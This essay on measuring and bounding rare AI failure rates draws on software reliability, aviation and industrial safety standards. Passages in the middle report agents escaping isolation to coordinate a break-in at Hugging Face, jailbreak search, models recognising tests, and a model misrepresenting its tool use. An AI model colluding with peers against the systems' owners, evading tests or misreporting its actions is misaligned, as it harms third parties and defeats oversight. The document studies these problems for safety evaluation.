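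Shared causes matter for a single system too, because all its conversations run on the same release. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a release of A has a defect that multiplies its errors by 100 for a whole year. A's bill for that year would be $1 billion. Its expected annual cost doubles to about $20 million, because the defect adds errors rather than only bunching them together. The worst 5% of years now average $208 million, with 1% of all years at $1 billion and another 4% at $10 million. A's VaR at 5% is still $10.0 million, because the defect's 1% probability is below the 5% cutoff.

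| Case | Expected cost | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A, independent errors | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| A, 1% chance of a defect lasting a year | $19.9 million | $208 million |
| A, same defect fixed within a week | $10.2 million | $13.8 million |
| B, independent errors | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
| B, large errors in batches of ten | $2.0 million | $21.0 million |

A release that gets one answer in ten wrong should be easy to notice, and fixing it within a week removes nearly all the extra risk. The remaining risk still makes A worse than B with independent errors. An operator could reduce that risk further by giving each new release to a small share of users first, which limits how many queries one defect can affect.

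Uncertainty about p affects a forecast the same way a shared defect does, because one unknown rate applies to every query. The evaluator who expected either no large errors from B or about twenty faced this uncertainty, even if B's errors were independent at any given rate.

### Evidence that failures cluster

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority of their outputs. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project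 with each other.

Each program then ran on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two where eight programs failed at once.

One of the Virginia programs failed 2,297 times and one of the California programs 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they failed together 325 times. Running both and stopping whenever they disagreed would still have reduced unnoticed failures from 936, for the better program alone, to at most 325. That is about a threefold improvement, whereas independent failures would have given an improvement of more than 400-fold.

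The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single problem and fairly short programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and they responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who assumes that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

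The idea is attracting new interest because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by one model could easily contain the same errors, so they may be less independent than the students' programs.

Language models also tend to fail on the same questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models from seven families. Without reference material, the models answered 73.5% correctly on average. If their errors had been independent and every question equally hard, the chance that all 34 would get a particular question wrong would have been less than one in 10¹⁹. Yet all 34 got the same two questions wrong. Mistakes in the answer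 key could explain those two, but the overlap extends well beyond them. On 15 questions, more than half of the models chose an answer that could lead to serious clinical harm, although such answers made up only 12% of the total.

Wind and colleagues also combined models into four groups of three that decided by majority vote. If three models each erred independently on 20% of questions, all three would be wrong on 0.8%. In the experiment, all three members of a group chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions on average, and on 6.5% when they could read passages from a radiology website. One group combined large models from three developers. With the website passages, its majority vote failed to give the right answer on 13% of questions. On 9% of questions, all three members chose the same wrong option, which would have misled a doctor who treated their agreement as confirmation.

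These models made their errors separately. Agents that can communicate can also cause each other to fail, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

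The failure rate depends on which agents we count. At most a few percent of all the agents launched took part in the attack, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the influence of the messages, because OpenAI had accidentally given most of the agents that found the board an impossible task, so they had more reason to cheat. Still, one agent found working credentials and later a way to make Hugging Face's server release unrelated data, and hundreds switched to the attack once another agent had confirmed that it worked. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as unethical but wanted to help their peers.

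Testing agents one at a time would not have measured this risk, because the group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone. The number of failures is also a poor measure of the loss. An operator could count 700 agents that broke the rules, but Hugging Face suffered one coordinated break-in, which might have done much the same damage with 100 attackers.

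### When people choose the queries

An average failure rate weights each query by how often people send it. Suppose B's developer redesigns B so that only one prompt can trigger a severe failure. The prompt does so 1% of the time, and ordinary users send it once in a billion queries. The average failure rate is then 1% of one in a billion, or 10⁻¹¹, which is just low enough to keep the chance of a severe failure at about 1% in a year of a billion queries.

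Someone who wants to cause the failure and knows the prompt can send it 100 times. The formula for at least one failure still applies, now with p = 1% and n = 100, and gives a 63% chance of success. With 459 attempts, the chance is 99%.

An attacker who doesn't know which prompt will cause a failure can search for one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in deployment. Once one person finds a working method, others can copy it, so misuse also produces failures with a shared cause.

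An operator therefore needs separate estimates for ordinary and hostile use. For hostile use, the number of attempts an attacker can make matters more than the service's total traffic. If the operator in the example blocks an account after ten attempts, an attacker's chance of success falls to 9.6% per account. The limit helps only if attackers can't easily open new accounts, and the estimate has to allow for those who can.

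### From small shares to head counts

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late 2026, by OpenAI's own count (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) gives the figure). If the shares of users showing signs of distress or heavy emotional dependence haven't changed since OpenAI estimated them in October 2025, they now correspond to these numbers:

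| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The groups overlap, so we can't add their sizes together. When OpenAI published the shares, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The counts are now 50% larger only because more people use the service.

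The weekly share alone isn't enough to work out how many people show signs of psychosis or mania in a year. If they are the same people every week, the yearly total is 840,000. If they are different people each week, it is about 44 million. The true number must lie between the two.

These are counts of users. To count failures, we also need to know how often the model responds badly to them. OpenAI's automated tests rated 91% of the updated model's responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as compliant with its rules. But OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to cause bad responses, and says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the remaining 9% to 1.8 million people and conclude that ChatGPT fails 162,000 of them a week.

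OpenAI estimates that the update reduced the rate of non-compliant responses in real conversations about self-harm by 65%. It doesn't give the rate before or after, so we can estimate only the relative change in the number of such responses. If the number of these conversations has grown by half, in line with the number of users, the number of non-compliant responses should still have fallen by almost half.

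A low failure rate across all messages can still mean many bad responses a day to people who may be suicidal. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 1.25 million messages. If, hypothetically, the model responded badly to one in 10,000 of these and never failed otherwise, its overall failure rate would be one in 20 million, but it would still give 125 bad responses a day.

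## How small a failure rate can testing establish?

So far we have assumed that we know how often systems A and B fail, but a developer usually has to find out by testing. This is easy for A, because 100,000 test queries would produce about 100 errors. B's severe errors are ten million times rarer than A's errors, so almost any practical test of B will find none, and the developer has to work out what they can conclude from that.

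### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs N independent queries and sees no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about exp(−Np). This is 5% when Np = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so if the rate were above 3/N, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. A clean test thus gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N, a result called the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

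The bound rises if the tester sees failures:

| Failures seen in N queries | Upper bound on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N |
| 1 | 4.7/N |
| 2 | 6.3/N |
| 5 | 10.5/N |

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after the fact, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. If there are no errors in all 500, it is below 0.6% at the same confidence level. A single error among the 500 would raise that bound to 0.95%.

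A service with an error rate of 0.6% and 100,000 patients a year would make 600 wrong prescriptions a year. That may be tolerable here, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm an error can do. The same 500 cases would be poor evidence for an AI that prescribed opioids. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 cases without an error. If the weekly sample covered 50 patients, the remaining 2,500 cases would take another 50 weeks, and the AI would have to stay the same throughout.

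Showing that B makes severe errors no more than once in 10 billion queries would take 30 billion queries without one, or thirty years of B's traffic. B would probably fail this test even if its true rate were exactly one in 10 billion, because it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30 billion queries without a severe error. To have a 90% chance of passing, B would need a true rate about 28 times lower than that.

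A 1% limit on the yearly chance of a severe failure allows about 0.01 expected failures a year. By the same arithmetic, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit takes 300 times as many test queries as the system will answer in the year, with no severe failures among them.

The largest companies could run a test of 30 billion queries. Broadwater used about 1,800 tokens to generate and judge each response, and at that rate the test would take 54 trillion tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure of roughly a quadrillion tokens a month for its Gemini models, so the test would use less than two days of that capacity. Smaller developers couldn't afford it, and an agent's task can use far more tokens than a short chat. Google would also need 30 billion realistic queries and a reliable way to judge the answers,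 which are harder to get than computing power.

Tests of a million queries are more common in research. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports such tests on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its failure rate was still 5.3 in a million (the rule of three gives 3 in a million, but the paper uses a higher confidence level). On one template, a small OpenAI model failed 0.025% of the time and a specialist mathematics model 0.061%. Each would more likely than not get a perfect score on 1,000 such problems, so a test of that size could easily miss the almost 2.5-fold difference between them.

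### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when safety-critical systems began to rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some of these systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. They had argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets them.

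In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable should run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one copy to fail would take 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Establishing the rate with 95% confidence from a test with no failures would take three times as long.

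They also asked whether a developer could extrapolate from how a program improves with each bug fix. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The exception could help with some uses of AI, though not with flight control, where ten or more inputs arrive every second. For example, a model that makes 100 important decisions a day would need about 11 million test cases without a failure to show at most a 1% chance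 of failure in a year, which is a large but feasible test. The exception would not help with a chatbot that has to answer billions of messages from users.

### Counting evidence from outside the test

A developer often has other reasons to trust a system, such as a simple design or a good record with an earlier version. A Bayesian can include these in a prior belief about the failure rate. But the resulting estimate may depend on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in 1,000.

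Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 queries, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10% on a rate just above one in 10,000. Each query without a failure makes the higher rate slightly less likely relative to the lower one, and about 8,300 such queries are enough to reach 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the assessor starts out only 50% confident, about 32,700 are needed, so the prior evidence does not reduce the amount of testing.

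This approach could reduce the testing B needs only if somebody already had strong reason to believe that its severe errors were much rarer than one in 10 billion. It is hard to see what could justify that belief about a language model.

A developer who finds a failure, retrains the model and starts a new test must decide whether to count the earlier results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep those results, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Based on the table above, this raises the total number of queries needed by about 60%.

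*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long enough run of successes can reduce confidence in a system if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. A very long clean run is unlikely if each test independently has a small chance of failure, but quite likely if all the tests tend to turn out the same way. The run is therefore evidence that the tests are correlated, in which case a thousand successes may provide little more evidence of reliability than one. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the system might be free of faults, since that would also explain the clean run. Assessors can sometimes believe this of a simple reactor protection system, but hardly of a language model that gives almost every possible response some probability.

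### Many answers to few prompts

Results from language-model tests are often correlated because testers reuse prompts. Broadwater's 9,000 responses per model came from only 90 prompts. If none of the responses had failed, the rule of three would have put the failure rate on those prompts below about 0.03%. For prompts outside the set, the test might amount to only 90 independent observations, as it would if each prompt either always failed or never did. The bound would then be 3.3%, a hundred times higher.

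Repeating a prompt reveals failures that don't appear in a single answer. With three answers per prompt, the four models in Broadwater's study scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 for safety. With 100 answers per prompt, every model had fewer prompts with no failures. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers, so beyond that point a tester would probably learn more from new prompts. The definition of failure mattered at least as much as the sampling. Changing the definition alone moved GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate from 1.3% to 7.8%.

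In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

### Making rare failures common

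A tester can estimate the rate of rare failures by making them more common and then correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal calculations so that it is more likely to give harmful answers, then sample from the altered version. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered model would.

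Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original model's failure rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model contains about 100 harmful ones to base the estimate on, while 500 from the original would probably contain none. In the experiments, this method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

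The estimate is correct on average, but it will usually be too low if the original model has a kind of failure that the altered one rarely produces, because most samples will miss that failure. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

Several newer methods vary the idea:

- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, partly undo a model's safety training, measure how the failure rate changes, and extrapolate back. With about 1,000 labeled answers they estimate rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.
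- Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version of itself and extrapolate along the blend. They need up to 30 times fewer answers, though the comparison was about sorting prompts into those that ever cause a failure and those that don't, and the straight-line trend they rely on may not hold elsewhere.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They stop periodically and spend more of the budget on half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

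These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. They used very small models, so they could find the true probabilities by running each model about 4 billion times. They then tested estimation methods that could use only 65,536 runs, on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

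One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the output and reweighted them. Another did no searching. It split the model's internal state on each run into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real runs into about 4 billion artificial ones. Searching worked better, but both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because it might work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method only makes the two parts uncorrelated, which is weaker than independent, so the estimates can be biased.

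The lowest rates so far come from a technique borrowed from physics. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and colleagues studied a tiny model that writes children's stories, and treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behavior. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and tends to keep the new version if it is harder to read. It then corrects for this selection to estimate how often the model would write such text on its own. They report that the 8 million texts they generated included some with properties that should occur only once in a hundred trillion.

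However, running the program for twice as long changed some estimates in the far tail by nearly their own size, so those estimates are reliable only to about a factor of ten. The technique also works best when the unwanted behavior comes in degrees, as readability does, so that a program can move towards worse text step by step. A mistaken $10 million payment either happens or doesn't, so a tester would first need some measure of how close the model came to making it.

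Like RoMA's bell curve, all these methods are hard to verify at very low rates. Researchers check them against brute-force sampling, so they can confirm an estimate only where brute force is still possible. For large models, that has mostly meant rates of around one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be once millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicts this from a small test, using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behavior. These probabilities vary even when every answer in the test is harmless, and the highest ones rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

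The forecast, called the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

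In practice, the exponent of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about one in 60. Even if every query looks harmless in testing, real use can therefore include a similar one that works after a few dozen attempts.

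The researchers tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous technical information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The method also predicted how often models with different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

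These are useful warnings, but a factor of ten is large for a limit on failure rates. As we saw, a tenfold rise in B's large errors would make A the better system by expected cost. The forecasts also relied on only ten queries, extended at most a thousand times beyond the test, and mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer.

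### Replaying real conversations

Artificial queries may miss what real users do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that uses real conversations instead. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. After release, OpenAI repeats the grading on real traffic to check how accurately the simulation predicted the model's behavior.

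In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. Their median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically get an estimate of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were around tenfold or more. For example, GPT-5.4 used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 35 of every 100,000 turns, 21 times the rate they had predicted. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering could reduce.

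Williams and colleagues had also predicted that their forecasts would beat the assumption that a new model fails as often as the last one. The forecasts did not beat it overall, but they did in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so the company still relies on adversarial testing for rare, severe failures. That testing can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. B's severe error is 50,000 times rarer than the method's limit.

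### When the test differs from real use

Every bound so far assumes test queries resemble real ones. If the kind of query that triggers a failure is 100 times as common in use as in the test, the true rate may be 100 times the bound, however many queries the tester ran. Small differences in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

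Replaying old conversations reduces this problem, but people may use a new model differently. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. The old conversations predicted current failure rates fairly well for ordinary chat, but the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with agents and tools, which few people used in 2023.

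Testers must also recognize failures. If Utah's physician notices only 80% of wrong prescriptions, 500 apparently clean cases show a rate below 0.75% instead of 0.6%. That correction is modest, but if a judge misses a whole class of failures, the bound is not valid for that class. When failures are rare, false alarms also become a problem. In a test of 30 billion queries, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 3 million false alarms, and somebody would have to find B's three or so real errors among them.

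OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so its median error of 1.5 doesn't reflect failures the grader missed. If the grader missed half of all failures both times, the forecasts would look just as accurate. Outside testers are at a further disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but it roughly tripled in cases where the model concealed its uncertainty.

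Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of traditional test material as a test, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. This is a strong argument for replay, since a model can't behave well only in tests if it can't tell which conversations are tests. This argument is weaker for agents, because their tools have to be simulated. In OpenAI's first attempt, another model could usually tell simulated sessions from real ones. Once the simulator had access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls, the other model did little better than chance.

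### Testing the safeguard as well

A developer who can't test for a very rare loss directly can sometimes test the steps that lead to it separately. Suppose B's $10 million errors are mistaken payments, and a separate check must approve each payment. If B attempts such a payment at most once in 100,000 queries, and the check misses at most one in 100,000 of those attempts, the loss occurs at most once in 10 billion queries.

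By the union bound, 97.5% confidence in each step gives 95% confidence in the result. Each step then takes about 370,000 clean trials, for a total of about 740,000 instead of 30 billion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes the same principle for agents whose harmful actions take several steps. A tester can start from an intermediate stage instead of waiting for the agent to reach it.

The saving depends on testing the check against the mistakes B would really make. A developer can easily generate 370,000 mistaken payments, but if B's own mistakes are unusually plausible, the check may miss a far larger share of them than it missed in the test. Collecting real examples is slow because B attempts a mistaken payment only once in 100,000 queries, so it would have to answer 37 billion queries to produce 370,000.

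## How do aviation, nuclear power and other fields set failure targets?

Aircraft designers also break a disaster into the separate failures that would cause it, which lets them aim for failure rates too low to measure on a whole aircraft. Suppose a plane loses its controls only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 40,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both happen in the same hour about once in 1.6 billion hours. Engineers can estimate this without flying that long, because a fleet soon produces enough single-system failures to measure their rate.

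### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe enough in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people around it, such as a total loss of braking, whatever combination of faults led to it. The FAA sorts these conditions by severity:

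| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion |

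The table is a series of chance constraints, each a hundred times stricter than the one before. The last class has no upper bound on severity, so the same probability limit applies to a failure that kills two people and one that kills 300.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system failures together should therefore cause at most one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion flight hours. By the union bound, the total then stays within the limit even if the conditions are not independent. The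 European guidance, as restated by the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2024), describes the number 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

Accounts differ on whether the target was meant to preserve the existing level of safety or improve it. Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an opinion piece in an aviation magazine, puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours, which would make the target a fourfold improvement. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) also justifies the target without using the accident record. If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they log about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime is about one.

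Rushby points out that manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of a single type, which fly more and last longer. A fleet of 5,000, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 450 million hours. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about 45 catastrophes. However, the FAA doesn't treat its figures as goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed using them along with other precautions have proved acceptably safe in service.

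The FAA also restricts how manufacturers may average failure rates. Suppose a fault can occur only during landing and does so on one landing in 100 million. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is one in a billion per hour, which would meet the limit. The FAA instead applies the one-in-a-billion limit to the whole flight, so the fault is ten times too frequent. The same rule would help with AI. Earlier we imagined a chatbot that responds badly to one in 10,000 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, which is only one in 20 million messages overall. Under the FAA's approach, the operator would have to defend the one-in-10,000 rate.

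### No single failure may cause a catastrophe

No single failure on a plane is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. The designer must assume that any one part will fail during a flight and show that the plane can survive. This rule is a worst-case bound over a set of scenarios that includes each possible single failure. It has a narrow exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree can't happen, but the FAA forbids manufacturers to use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

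The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two hydraulic systems that share a pipe, or two computers with the same programming error, don't count as backups for each other. Knight and Leveson's experiment also suggests that whoever claims independence should have to prove it.

A backup also provides no protection if it has already failed unnoticed. The FAA acknowledges in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a change to its regulations, that its earlier rules could allow an aircraft to have a hidden failure that would become catastrophic once a second part failed. Manufacturers must now eliminate such hidden failures where practical and limit how long the rest can last. One accepted method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below one in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at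 least every 100 hours. An AI company that relies on a filter to block dangerous answers could apply the same rule by regularly testing the filter with answers it should block.

These targets depend on classifying each failure correctly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a wrong reading from one sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of this software as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognize the problem and correct it quickly. The ban on single failures therefore didn't apply. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate how likely crew errors are, so it asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and can respond in time. An AI developer who calls a failure minor because a person will catch it should have to provide similar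 evidence.

### Rates per demand and per hour

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the failure rates for each:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
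|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The level depends on how much the safety system has to reduce the risk. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once in ten years, and the company decides it can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which puts it in level 3. Like the FAA's limits, this is a chance constraint, but the company accounts for severity earlier, when it decides how often it can tolerate an explosion.

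Rates per demand apply to systems that have to act no more than once a year, and rates per hour apply to those that act more often or continuously. The two scales roughly match at one demand a year, where a system that fails on one demand in 10,000 would fail about once in 88 million hours.

Using the wrong scale can make a system look much safer than it is. In the last section, we supposed that B attempts a mistaken payment once in 100,000 queries and that a separate check misses one in 100,000 of those attempts. That puts the check at the best end of level 4 on the per-demand scale. But at a billion queries a year, B attempts 10,000 mistaken payments, so the check misses one about every ten years, or 88,000 hours. That failure rate is too high for even level 1 on the per-hour scale.

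The standard also suggests how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each level. For level 4, at 95% confidence, it suggests 300,000 demands or 3 billion hours without a failure. These figures are the rule of three applied to the strict end of each range. A single copy would have to run for about 340,000 years to reach 3 billion hours.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

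Manufacturers can't demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing software either, and aviation guidelines don't require them to estimate one. The guidelines, currently DO-178C, assign software to one of five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more reviews, tests and documentation, and people outside the development team must do some of the checking. Rushby counts 66 objectives at level A in the previous edition, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D. According to DO-178C, as Daniels and Tudor quote it, meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

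This is because software doesn't wear out. Pumps break at random after some amount of use, and engineers can measure how long they last on average. A program with a mistake fails only when it meets the conditions that trigger the mistake, and it fails every time it meets them. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will work for 35,040 hours, giving its users false confidence, and then fail on the next leap day.

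Other researchers reply that nobody knows when a triggering input will arrive, so failures can still look random from outside. This argument is accepted in IEC 61508 but not in DO-178C. The argument for a failure rate is stronger for language models, because their word choice is usually partly random. Daniels and Tudor's warning still applies when the inputs change.

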